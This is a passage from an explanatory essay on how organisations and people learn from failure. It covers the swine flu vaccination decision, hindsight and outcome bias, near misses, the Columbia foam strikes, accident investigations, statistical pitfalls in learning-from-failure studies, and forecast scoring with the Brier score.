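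The natural counterfactual is therefore to stockpile the vaccine, which is a small change to what happened because someone proposed it at the time. Since no epidemic came, a stockpile would have prevented the roughly 400 extra cases of paralysis, about one in twenty of which were fatal. However, officials who opposed stockpiling had argued that influenza could spread across the country faster than clinics could vaccinate people. That fear was reasonable, as the actual programme took eleven weeks to reach 40 million people.

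Nobody had put a probability on the danger in the official papers, but in interviews afterwards, experts gave Neustadt and Fineberg private odds of between about 2% and 20%. The 1957 pandemic killed around 70,000 Americans, so a 2% chance of another like it amounts to 1,400 expected deaths. If vaccinating people early instead of waiting would have prevented a tenth of those, it would have saved 140 lives on average, against about 20 deaths from the vaccine. The one-tenth figure is only an assumption, and the calculation leaves out money and public trust, but it suggests that the decision was easier to defend than its outcome makes it look. Sencer and a colleague, Donald Millar, argued similarly in 2006 that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake.

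Neustadt and Fineberg's more durable criticism was that officials had not planned to reconsider their decision. They never said what evidence would make them slow down, and the programme went ahead although nobody had found the virus spreading anywhere else by the end of the summer. Its defenders could reply that the 1918 pandemic was also fairly mild in the spring and became deadly in the autumn. Even so, a scheduled review would have taken little effort, whether or not the virus came back.

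### Hindsight bias

Reviewers of a case like this know how it ended and have trouble setting that knowledge aside. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff began studying this problem after reading Roberta Wohlstetter's history of the attack on Pearl Harbor. As he recalls in *Hindsight bias*, her book described how people blamed the naval commander for missing signals that had been lost among many others.

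*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, reprinted from 1975) reported three experiments with Israeli students. In the first, about 370 students read short passages about unfamiliar events, such as a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Some were also told, in a final sentence, that one of the four had happened. Students who weren't told an outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Those told that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory 38%, compared with 21% among students who weren't told an outcome. In all 24 such comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher chance when told it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

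Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed relevant. Students read in the passage that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". They rated the relevance of this sentence at 4.3 out of 7 if they did not know the outcome, and at 5.8 if they thought the British had won. An investigator who uses a known outcome to pick out the important evidence may also give more weight to facts that fit that outcome.

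Some of this could be legitimate learning. Fischhoff imagines a judge who has seen the Gurkhas win two of four identical wars. If they also win the next one, the judge has good reason to raise the estimate of their chances from 50%. So in a second experiment, he asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who did not know the outcome, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. These students either did not notice the effect of knowing the outcome or could not undo it.

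Attempts to replicate the original result have had mixed outcomes. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three attempts and classes two as failures, including one in 2025 by Seda and colleagues. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 when they repeated the second experiment with 890 people. The wider literature is more favourable, with a 2004 meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues finding an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations across 95 studies. Hindsight bias is probably real but moderate, and its size seems to vary with the task.

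Knowing the outcome also distorts people's memory of their own predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Mao. Weeks or months later, the same people remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. The swine flu experts gave their estimates of 2% to 20% after the pandemic had failed to arrive, so the estimates they held in March 1976 may well have been higher.

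Fischhoff thought that, in the long run, hindsight bias keeps people from learning. An event that surprises people is a sign that their picture of the world is wrong. If they come to believe that they saw it coming, they have no reason to change that picture. He suggested that the bias arises because working backwards from an outcome hides the other ways things could have gone, just as a person who solves a maze from the exit does not notice where someone coming from the entrance might get lost.

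### Blaming the decision for the outcome

Hindsight bias makes an outcome look more probable than it was. Outcome bias, which is judging a decision by its result, can occur even when the probability is fixed and known. In experiments by Baron and Hershey, students read about a 55-year-old man with chest pain whose physician decided on a bypass operation. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

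In their last experiment, the worse decision had the better outcome. They asked 111 students whether they would let another student gamble for them. That student could draw from an ordinary deck of cards, half of them red, or from a mystery deck with an unknown proportion of red, and a red card won $20. In one version, the student drew from the mystery deck and won, then switched to the ordinary deck and won again. In another, the student lost with the mystery deck, switched, and lost again. Switching made more sense after the loss, because the black card was a reason to expect fewer red cards in the mystery deck. But when the student won, 13 participants became more willing to let the student choose for them and 1 became less willing. When the student lost, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

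The participants were students judging simple written cases. Outside the laboratory, people often know less than the decision maker did, and then the outcome is fair evidence about the quality of the decision. Baron and Hershey say that if people know only the outcome, it is reasonable for them to suspect that a disaster such as a space shuttle accident came from bad decisions. By this standard, the end of the swine flu programme was a good reason to hold an inquiry, but a much weaker reason to condemn Sencer once the inquiry had established what he knew in March.

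### Why near misses can reassure people

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argued that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures because they tend to count near misses as successes. In one study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a space mission manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much lower after a failure.

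In further studies, participants decided whether a Mars rover should keep driving when forecasters expected a dust storm. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed chose to drive on more often than the others, even though both groups were given the same probability of damage. They seemed to accept that probability but feel safer, although the rover's earlier luck gave them no reason to feel safer if the probability was correct.

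A near miss can make people less cautious, depending on how it is described. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), gave people scenarios about evacuating a house before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in the hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. If a past near miss looked like a disaster that did not occur (a "resilient" near miss), people took fewer precautions than those who were given no near miss. If it was described as a disaster that almost occurred (a "vulnerable" near miss), this effect disappeared or reversed. The pattern held for people with different amounts of experience of the hazard, but they were responding to written scenarios rather than real danger.

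Both readings are partly right. The risk of disaster is the chance that a dangerous situation arises, multiplied by the chance that it then ends badly. A near miss raises the estimate of the first chance, because a dangerous situation arose, and lowers the estimate of the second, because it didn't end in disaster. People who see resilience in a near miss focus on the escape, while those who see luck focus on how often the danger arises and give little credit for escaping it.

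Suppose a small airline has had 4 close encounters in 100 flights, a rate of 4%, and no collisions. If it starts with no idea how such encounters end and treats every possible chance of collision as equally likely, it should estimate a 1 in 6 chance that the next one ends in a collision. Multiplying the two gives an estimated risk of about 0.67% per flight. If the next flight has a close encounter and the pilot avoids a collision, the rate of encounters rises to 5 in 101, the estimated chance that one ends in a collision falls to 1 in 7, and the overall risk estimate rises slightly, to 0.71%. If the next flight is uneventful instead, the estimate falls to 0.66%. So in this model a near miss is a worse sign than an uneventful flight, although the escape offsets most of the increase in estimated risk from the extra encounter.

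The lesson of a near miss also depends on what prevented the disaster. If a warning system worked as intended, the airline has some evidence that the system is good, but it has no such reassurance if the aircraft missed each other only because one was running late. This distinction can be hard to draw from statistics. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) describes a study which found that aircraft were in near-collision conditions 31% more often at Atlanta than at Minneapolis. The researchers asked whether this meant that Atlanta was more dangerous or that its controllers were better at handling aircraft close together.

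In that study, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley also tested the laboratory findings on real organisations, using records of US airlines from 1990 to 2007. They found that airlines had fewer accidents after an accident of their own or another airline's, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but did not improve after near misses without clear signs of danger. This fits the experiments well, though accident records cannot show what managers were thinking. Near-miss reporting systems are meant to ensure that such events at least reach someone who might see the danger.

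### Superstitious learning

People can also learn a false lesson from a success. Levitt and March's (1988) review, *Organizational Learning*, uses the term "superstitious learning" for cases where people feel strongly that they have learned something but have misunderstood the link between their actions and the results. In an example from the organisation theorists Argyris and Schon, managers credit a new policy for a rise in profits, although the market may simply have improved. The review also cites March's suggestion that such beliefs appeal to managers because they support the idea that managers are in control.

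People are more likely to misread the results of decisions they rarely make. A shopkeeper who changes prices every week will eventually see sales fall after a change meant to raise them. A company that makes one large acquisition every few years has few chances to be proved wrong, and its executives may disagree for years about whether the last one worked.

Maurizio Zollo found evidence of the effect in a 2009 study of acquisitions by US banks, *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions*. When managers believed their earlier acquisitions had been more successful, their next one tended to perform worse. If their beliefs had been uninformative, they should have had no relationship to performance, so the negative relationship suggests that confidence itself did harm. This evidence comes from real companies making expensive decisions, but confidence was not randomly assigned. Managers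 who felt successful may also have gone on to attempt harder acquisitions, which would produce the same pattern even if they had read the past correctly.

### Foam strikes before the loss of Columbia

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) for the way people gradually come to accept a departure from the design as normal because nothing bad has followed. She used it to explain why NASA kept flying the space shuttle even though hot gas had repeatedly damaged its rubber seals. She argued that managers had mostly followed the rules. Each time, they had analysed the latest damage and judged the risk acceptable under the agency's procedures, which made it easier to accept slightly worse damage the next time.

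Seventeen years after Challenger, NASA lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, following a similar history. Insulating foam covered the Shuttle's external fuel tank, and the design requirements prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could hit the orbiter. Foam came off from the first flight onwards, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that it had done so on more than 80% of the 79 flights with usable photographs. Engineers at first treated the damage as a threat to safety, but as Shuttles kept returning with repairable dents, NASA came to treat it as maintenance between flights.

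In October 2002 a large piece of foam broke away from a ramp near the front of the Space Shuttle's fuel tank and dented one of the booster rockets. NASA had classed earlier losses from this ramp as in-flight anomalies, which required engineers to resolve the problem. This time managers assigned a less urgent study, with a deadline after the next two launches. The second was Columbia's, on 16 January 2003. Foam from the same ramp hit its left wing 82 seconds after launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers cancelled the requests. On 1 February hot gas entered the wing during re-entry, and Columbia broke up, killing all seven people on board.

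Investigators know of six earlier flights that lost foam from that ramp, and all six landed safely. If the risk of disaster was the same on each flight, six safe landings rule out only a risk above 39%, with 95% confidence. Those flights also did not test the worst case, because the foam had not hit the front edge of a wing with such force. When investigators later fired a piece of foam at a sample of the wing's front edge, it made a hole about 40 centimetres across. Many at NASA had doubted that light foam could do this, so the test confirmed a step in the explanation of the accident that critics could reasonably have questioned.

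The story is also easy to misread in hindsight. At the time of the accident, NASA had granted more than 3,000 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy a Shuttle, so warnings about foam had to compete for attention with warnings about other parts. The decision after the October strike is better evidence of normalisation than the disaster itself, because managers made it and recorded their reasons before anyone knew what would happen to Columbia.

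## Do post-mortems and accident investigations prevent later failures?

After the loss of Columbia, investigators went through 30,000 documents, interviewed more than 200 people and recommended 29 changes at NASA, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. A post-mortem can be this large, or as small as a team's 20-minute talk after an exercise. Good evidence shows that the short talks improve performance on tasks people repeat. It is much harder to show that investigations prevent later disasters, and some well-known statistical studies may have found learning where none occurred.

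### How a good review works

Investigators first have to preserve the evidence, because it can disappear within hours. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the most recent two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off in time, so it recorded over the crew's conversation during the emergency. Memories change too, especially after witnesses hear other people's explanations, so investigators should interview them early and separately.

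The next step is a timeline of what happened and what each person knew at each point, which helps reviewers to resist hindsight bias.

Investigators then separate the trigger, which set off one particular accident, from underlying conditions, which make many different accidents more likely. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) describes an airline that had two accidents within a year. In the first, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane, and in the second, maintenance workers forgot to replace covers on the engines, and both engines lost oil in flight. The accidents seemed unrelated until the airline noticed that the pilot and the maintenance workers had all been in a hurry, at a company that made on-time departure a key goal. Retraining the pilot would not have prevented the second accident.

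Many investigations stop at the immediate cause of an accident. Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr (2011), in *The Complexity of Failure*, cite an analysis of US aviation accidents from 1999 to 2006, in which investigators attributed 96% in large part to the flight crew. In 81%, they named people as the only cause. But underlying conditions are harder to confirm. Anyone who studies only an airline that has just had two accidents will probably find something in its culture that seems to explain them, such as a concern for punctuality, which most airlines share. A fairer test would be whether similar airlines with fewer accidents put less pressure on their staff.

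The review should then recommend specific changes, each with a deadline and a person responsible for it. A redesign that makes a mistake impossible is usually better than an instruction to take more care, because it doesn't rely on people remembering.

Finally, someone has to check that people made the recommended changes. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that Air France had not made changes to the aircraft's water deflector that British Airways had recommended in 1995.

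It is harder to check that a change worked. Suppose an organisation has a disaster every ten years on average, and a reform halves the risk. The chance of no disasters in the next 20 years is about 37% with the reform and 14% without it, so even 20 years without a disaster would raise the odds that the reform worked by a factor of less than 3. The organisation can learn faster by counting precursors, such as pieces of foam falling off a fuel tank, if it has identified the right ones.

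### Protecting people who report mistakes

In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, after its pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other, killing all 92 people on board. NASA (2021) recounts that six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the controllers in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, but the airline had no system for passing the warning to others.

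In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a programme to collect such reports. It received none in six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The pilots' union objected to sending the information to the agency that punishes pilots, and argued that NASA should collect it instead. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976. Its analysts remove names and other identifying details before sharing a report.

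The FAA also agreed to waive penalties for some people who report. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists the conditions, which include reporting within ten days and having no violation on record in the previous five years. The violation must also have been inadvertent, and the waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. The system has now collected more than 2 million reports. When it had 1.4 million, NASA said it had never revealed a reporter's identity and had issued over 6,000 safety alerts.

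AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* gives a total of over 100,000 reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System for 2023, 52% more than in 2020. NASA took the increase as a good sign, but part of it probably reflects more flying, since the pandemic had grounded many flights in 2020. The figures show that people will report mistakes if they feel safe doing so, but not how many accidents the reports prevented.

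Other organisations may punish people for far more failures than their executives think are blameworthy. The management scholar Amy Edmondson asked executives what share of their organisations' failures were truly blameworthy, and they usually said 2% to 5%. When she asked what share were treated as blameworthy, they said 70% to 90%.

Protecting people from blame has drawbacks. A pilot who broke a rule may go unpunished, and passengers never find out who it was. A manager who ignored warnings may keep the job and ignore later ones. Removing names also prevents other investigators from asking the person further questions.

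Aviation deals with this partly by separating the search for causes from the search for someone to punish. Under international rules, the purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, and US courts cannot use the official accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Victims can still sue, but their lawyers must rely on other evidence. This separation does not determine which mistakes deserve protection. The pilot who skipped de-icing to save time did so deliberately, but the airline encouraged such choices.

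### Debriefs after repeated tasks

Two meta-analyses have combined studies of debriefs, also called after-action reviews. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) found an average effect on performance of d = 0.67 across 46 samples, with 2,136 individuals or teams. Keiser and Arthur (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review*, found d = 0.79 across 61 studies, using a broader set of training outcomes.

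The statistic d expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations:

d = (average with debriefs − average without) / standard deviation

If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, d = 0.67 means that debriefs raised the average by 6.7 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who had debriefs did better than about 75% of those who did not. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli call this a 25% improvement, which matches the rise from the 50th percentile to the 75th. It does not mean that people made 25% fewer mistakes.

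The true effect may be somewhat smaller. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's average falls to 0.54 standard deviations without three studies that reported very large effects. The average was 0.58 in studies that measured performance objectively, compared with 1.07 in those that relied on ratings. Many studies also did not assign participants at random. Even so, an effect of half a standard deviation is impressive for debriefs that averaged 18 minutes.

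It is less clear what makes a debrief work. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found an effect size of 0.75 with a facilitator and 0.25 without one, though few studies lacked a facilitator. Keiser and Arthur found that participants led some of the most effective debriefs themselves, either as a team or with an objective record such as a video. They also found that a high degree of structure improved debriefs in the military but made little difference in health care.

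These results may not carry over to rare events. Of Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's 46 samples, 40 came from simulations. Studies typically included about three debriefs, so participants could soon try again and find out if they had drawn the wrong lesson. After a rare disaster, an organisation may act on a wrong lesson for decades before finding out. The meta-analyses are good evidence for debriefing a crew that has just practised an engine failure, but they provide little evidence about whether an inquiry into a unique disaster will find the right cause.

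### Do whole industries learn from disasters?

Most organisations have too few disasters for anyone to measure whether they learn from them, so researchers have pooled data from whole industries.

Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, studied more than 4,600 attempts to launch rockets into orbit between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. They concluded that organisations learned more from failures than from successes and remembered the lessons longer. They estimated that after a year, organisations kept 89% of what they learned from a failure but 34% of what they learned from a success. At those rates, 56% of the knowledge from a failure would remain after five years, compared with less than 1% of the knowledge from a success. The researchers inferred these rates from how quickly the statistical effect of past launches faded, rather than measuring knowledge directly.

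In *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (2009), Peter Madsen analysed 938 fatal accidents at US coal mines between 1983 and 2006. After a fatal accident, the risk of another at the same mine was about 85% lower for two years but back to normal after about five, according to BYU News' *On 2-year-anniversary of disaster, BYU study on mine safety finds Crandall Canyon*. A minor accident lowered the risk of a fatal one by only 7%, for a year. Madsen suggested that the lessons are lost because people leave. Annual staff turnover in mining was 37%, so if everyone was equally likely to leave, only about 10% of the people working at a mine when an accident happened would still be there five years later.

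The 85% figure probably depends on very few accidents. An average mine had a fatal accident once every 250 years, so 938 average mines would have about eight in two years, and an 85% reduction would leave about one. Large mines have accidents more often, but there were probably still few repeat accidents.

Madsen also found that a fatal accident lowered the risk at other US mines by 2.5% to 3%. This smaller reduction may prevent more accidents because it applies to so many mines. An 85% reduction at one average mine prevents less than 0.01 fatal accidents over two years. The whole industry had about 39 fatal accidents a year, so a 2.5% reduction everywhere would prevent about one a year. If these estimates are roughly right, most of the benefit of an investigation goes to organisations that did not have the accident.

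Haunschild and Sullivan studied accidents and lesser incidents at US airlines from 1983 to 1997. Airlines whose past accidents and incidents had more varied causes later had fewer accidents and incidents. This held mainly for airlines that flew few types of aircraft. The researchers suggest that varied causes force an airline to look for underlying conditions, such as the rush to leave on time that was a shared cause of the two accidents. But airlines with more past events also tended to have more varied causes (correlation 0.82), so it is hard to tell whether they learned from the variety or from having more events to study.

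### How a regression can find learning in random data

Statistical studies usually found that organisations learned from failure, while researchers who observed organisations closely usually found that they did not. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) suspected that the usual statistical method was partly responsible for the disagreement.

That method predicts the result of each attempt from the number of past successes and the number of past failures. If more past failures go with a lower chance of failing again, researchers conclude that the organisation learned from them. Bennett and Snyder tested the method on invented data, in which each of 1,000 attempts had a 1% chance of failure whatever had happened before. In one example, the regression estimated that each past failure lowered the chance of another by 3.1 percentage points, a statistically significant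 result even though the true effect was zero.

Grouping the attempts by how many failures came before them shows how this happens. The first group is a series of successes ending in the first failure. Each later group starts after one failure and ends with the next, except that the last group may end without one. Within each group, the failure comes when the total number of successes is highest, so the regression estimates that successes make failure more likely. When a new group starts, the total number of failures has risen by one and a new series of successes begins, so the regression estimates that the earlier failure made later ones less likely.

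The usual tests of statistical significance also do not work on the running totals. Each total includes all the good and bad luck up to that point, so it drifts instead of settling around an average. In Bennett and Snyder's simulated data, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time gave one closer to half the time.

They then applied the standard method to 41,704 real liver transplants in the United States, counting a patient's death within a day as a failure. The method showed strong learning from failure. But when they replaced the real deaths with random ones, the apparent learning was twice as strong.

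They proposed instead counting only the failures in a short series of recent attempts. This method correctly detected no learning in random data, and the right amount in simulated data that contained some. They found little evidence of learning in about 111,600 transplants. If the previous patient at a centre had died within a day, the next patient's risk of doing so was about 0.8 percentage points higher (the average risk was 1.1%).

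Transplant centres may still learn from their failures. A centre with exhausted staff might lose two patients in a row, which could hide any improvement after the first death. Bennett and Snyder also looked only at the next ten transplants, which take an average centre about three months, so they would have missed the effects of a review that took longer.

So the standard regressions can show learning where none occurred. Bennett and Snyder did not rerun the earlier studies, and they say that some may be unaffected because their designs differ. They list Madsen and Desai's study and Haunschild and Sullivan's among those with similar designs. Madsen and Desai's seems the most likely to be affected, because it used both running totals and its main finding is what the flaw would produce. Haunschild and Sullivan used an airline's age instead of its total of successes. The flaw should make experience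 look harmful, but they found that older airlines had fewer accidents, which is mildly reassuring. Madsen's coal-mining study is not on the list, and it found an effect that disappears within five years, which totals that only grow would not obviously produce.

Researchers have been slow to take the criticism into account. Liu and Triantis, in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, still cite all three industry studies as showing a clear pattern. But Bennett and Snyder's paper won a best paper award from its journal in 2026. The award committee, quoted in Academy of Management's *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026* (2026), said that close observation of organisations is more informative here than large samples unless researchers apply the proposed remedies.

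### Why aviation is the strongest case

Civil aviation's reputation for safety rests on its accident record rather than on these regressions. By the late 1990s, fatal accidents on US airlines happened about once in three million flights. Critical systems on jetliners also seem to meet the standard of less than one failure per billion hours, which testing cannot confirm. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) set out to explain how the industry achieved this reliability.

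John Downer, who studies the sociology of technology, argues that engineers made airliners reliable by learning from faults that appeared in service, rather than through better tests and calculations. Airlines flew large numbers of nearly identical aircraft for so many hours that very rare faults eventually appeared, and investigators then worked out what the tests had missed. In the early 1950s, for example, two de Havilland Comets crashed because cracks had formed at the corners of their rectangular windows. Pressure tests had not revealed the problem. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since.

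Manufacturers also changed their designs very slowly. A lesson about one aircraft is useful for the next only if the two are similar. Computerised flight controls and composite materials seemed likely to save weight and fuel, but manufacturers did not adopt them until air forces had used them for decades. Regulators could therefore judge a new airliner largely by the record of earlier ones.

Downer gives Concorde as an example of an aircraft that broke with this tradition. It needed new wings, new alloys and an unusually high cruising altitude to fly twice as fast as other airliners. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights, with one fatal crash. If Concorde had been as safe as ordinary US airliners of the time, the chance of any fatal crash in that many flights would have been about 1.7%. Concorde had flown for 24 years before the crash and had a reputation for safety,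 but it had made far too few flights to justify that reputation.

In *Rational Accidents*, Downer extends the argument to other technologies that must not fail. Nuclear reactors are too few and too varied to learn about in the same way. Raju counted roughly 15,000 reactor-years of experience worldwide, which is about 130 million hours, well short of a billion, and spread across many designs. Aviation's success is therefore a poor reason to trust predictions about reactors, even if the engineers are just as careful.

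This explanation fits the history well, but it is hard to test. Engines, navigation and training all improved over the same decades, and nobody can rerun the history of aviation without accident investigations. Some of those improvements came out of investigations, so the effects of the two are difficult to separate even in principle. Much of what aviation learned also came from crashes that killed people.

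Investigators' independence probably helped too. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, while the FAA makes the rules. Because the NTSB does not have to defend the rules, it can more easily say that a rule was inadequate. But it can only recommend changes, and others may act too slowly. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, investigators soon suspected software that had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In March 2019 another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia after the same software pushed its nose down, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

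An industry can also lose the habits that made it safe. The door plug that blew out of a Boeing airliner in 2024 was missing bolts. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer points out that recent airliner failures have usually come from subtle problems that no test had revealed, whereas a missing bolt is easy to prevent. He sees the missing bolts as a sign that Boeing's culture has deteriorated, although he warns against drawing large conclusions from a few events. Regulators cannot fully enforce good safety habits. For instance, they can demand more scrutiny of a new design than of a light modification, but someone still has to judge whether a design counts as new.

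### Why the evidence from hospitals is weaker

Many hospitals carry out a root cause analysis after a patient suffers serious harm. A team reconstructs what happened, looks for underlying causes and recommends changes, much as aviation investigators do, but the evidence that this makes patients safer is weaker. Bennett and Snyder's transplant data do not directly test whether these reviews work because they do not show which deaths led to one. In a detailed study of nursing, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) concluded that hospitals were not learning from the problems and errors their staff met every day.

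Failures are in some ways harder to investigate in hospitals than in airlines. A sound aircraft should not crash, but a very ill patient may die even if nobody makes a mistake, so it is often unclear whether a death was due to a failure in care. Operating theatres rarely have an equivalent of a flight recorder. The review team usually works for the hospital and may know the people involved. Its recommendations may also never reach other hospitals, whereas a fault in one Boeing 737 matters to every airline that flies them.

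A single hospital also cannot easily tell whether its changes worked. Suppose surgeons leave an instrument inside a patient once in 10,000 operations, and a hospital does 10,000 operations a year. After one such case, the hospital changes its procedures. Even if the changes were useless, it would have a 37% chance of no cases in the next year. But if 100 hospitals of this size made the same change, and their yearly total fell from an expected 100 cases to 70, a fall that large would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening by luck alone.

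Hospitals treat enough patients to test recommended changes, and they could do so more often. Randomly chosen hospitals could adopt a change before the others, and the two groups' results could then be compared. Airlines have too few crashes to test changes this way.

### When an investigation is likely to help

An investigation is most likely to prevent later failures if investigators can establish the cause. Schulze, Barlow and Angus, in *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments*, note that most evidence of organisations learning from failure comes from settings where causes are fairly clear and failures are few. They consider it an open question whether organisations learn when causes are unclear and failures are common, and think such failures might even reduce an organisation's later chances of success. Some of the evidence they refer to may also have the flaw that Bennett and Snyder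 found.

Knowing the cause of a failure helps only if the next case is similar enough for the lesson to apply. Someone with the power to make changes also has to act before the next failure, and the organisation needs a record that remains after its staff leave. Boeing, for example, keeps a book of lessons from aircraft in service, which its engineers consult when they plan a new airliner.

Investigating a decision that was the first of its kind is less likely to prevent later failures, because the next case may have little in common with it. But an investigation can still find weaknesses in how people made the decision, and these may recur in different circumstances. For example, Neustadt and Fineberg's advice to decide beforehand what evidence would change the plan would still apply to a pandemic that didn't involve influenza.

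## Does scoring forecasts improve judgement, and how far ahead?

A post-mortem has to establish what people expected before the event, and their memories of that are unreliable. Forecasters can avoid this problem by writing down a probability, a deadline and a rule for deciding whether the event happened. When the deadline passes, they get feedback that they cannot easily reinterpret.

A written record of forecasts is essential because hindsight bias distorts people's memory of them. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974), a study of forecasts about President Nixon's trips abroad, found that the distortion grew with time. After two weeks, 67% of participants tended to overstate the chances they had given to events they believed had happened. After three to six months, 84% did. People who had made no forecast, and only guessed what they would have said, showed much the same bias,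 so making a forecast gives little protection unless someone keeps a record of it. The original forecasts also revealed errors that participants' memories concealed. Participants believed that about 10% of the events they had called impossible had happened, but hardly any of the events they remembered calling unlikely had.

Giving forecasts as numbers also prevents misunderstandings about how likely something is. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", and he took this to mean that the odds were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues tell this story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, and use 888,328 forecasts of world events to test whether numerical precision adds information. Rounding the forecasts to coarse categories,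 like the seven verbal ones in US intelligence guidelines, consistently made them less accurate.

A good resolution rule passes what forecasters call the clairvoyance test, meaning that someone who could see the future could answer the question without asking what it meant. "Will North Korea become a nuclear power?" fails this test. A better question is whether, by a given date, North Korea will officially declare that it has nuclear weapons and back this up with at least one verifiable test explosion.

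### The Brier score

The usual way to score a probability comes from Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is

(f − x)²

where f is the forecast probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives a government a 90% chance of falling this year and another gives it 60%. If it falls, the first scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and the second scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it survives, they score 0.81 and 0.36. Anyone who says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

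Forecasters get the best score on average by stating what they really believe. If the true chance of an event is p, the expected score for a forecast of f is

p(f − 1)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The forecaster cannot control the first term on the right, and the second is zero only if f = p. If the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and 0.30 for 100%. This works because the distance between forecast and outcome is squared. Without the squaring, a forecaster who believed the chance was 70% would do best by forecasting 100%. Brier (1950) wrote that a forecaster who exaggerates under the squared rule "is fooling nobody but himself" (*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*).

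Brier's own version adds the squared errors for every possible answer, including "no". This doubles the score on a yes-or-no question, so scores run from 0 to 2 and a 50% forecast scores 0.5.

A good score requires more than calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Brier gave an example of ten forecasts covering ten periods, three of them with rain. Someone who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella, and would have scored 0.42 on Brier's scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts scored 0.19 because the forecaster also distinguished wet periods from dry ones, an ability called discrimination.

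### Did experts do no better than chance?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock used such scores to test political experts. His *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) compared their forecasts with those of well-informed laypeople and with simple extrapolation from current trends. Collins's *Expert Political judgment* describes a typical question, in which an expert divided ten points among three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between.

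According to a review of *Superforecasting*, the 2015 sequel by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, the study covered 82,361 forecasts by 284 experts. About 15% of the events that experts gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of the events they considered sure things did not. The review took this to mean that experts did little better than a dart-throwing chimpanzee, and the results are often described that way.

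Judging by the same figures, though, the experts clearly knew something, even if they were badly overconfident. If a chimpanzee picked one of three outcomes at random and declared it impossible, that outcome would happen about 33% of the time. If it declared the outcome certain, it would be wrong about 67% of the time. In their later paper, Tetlock and colleagues reject the chimpanzee reading outright. Tetlock also told 80,000 Hours, in *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, that using the book to dismiss expert opinion was "a somewhat dangerous misreading".

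Specialists did little better in their own field than experts from other fields did. They also had trouble beating a rule that extrapolated from base rates when forecasting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Collins's *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* reports that "foxes", who combined many small and sometimes conflicting ideas, were better calibrated than "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything. Foxes were also better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

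### The Good Judgment Project

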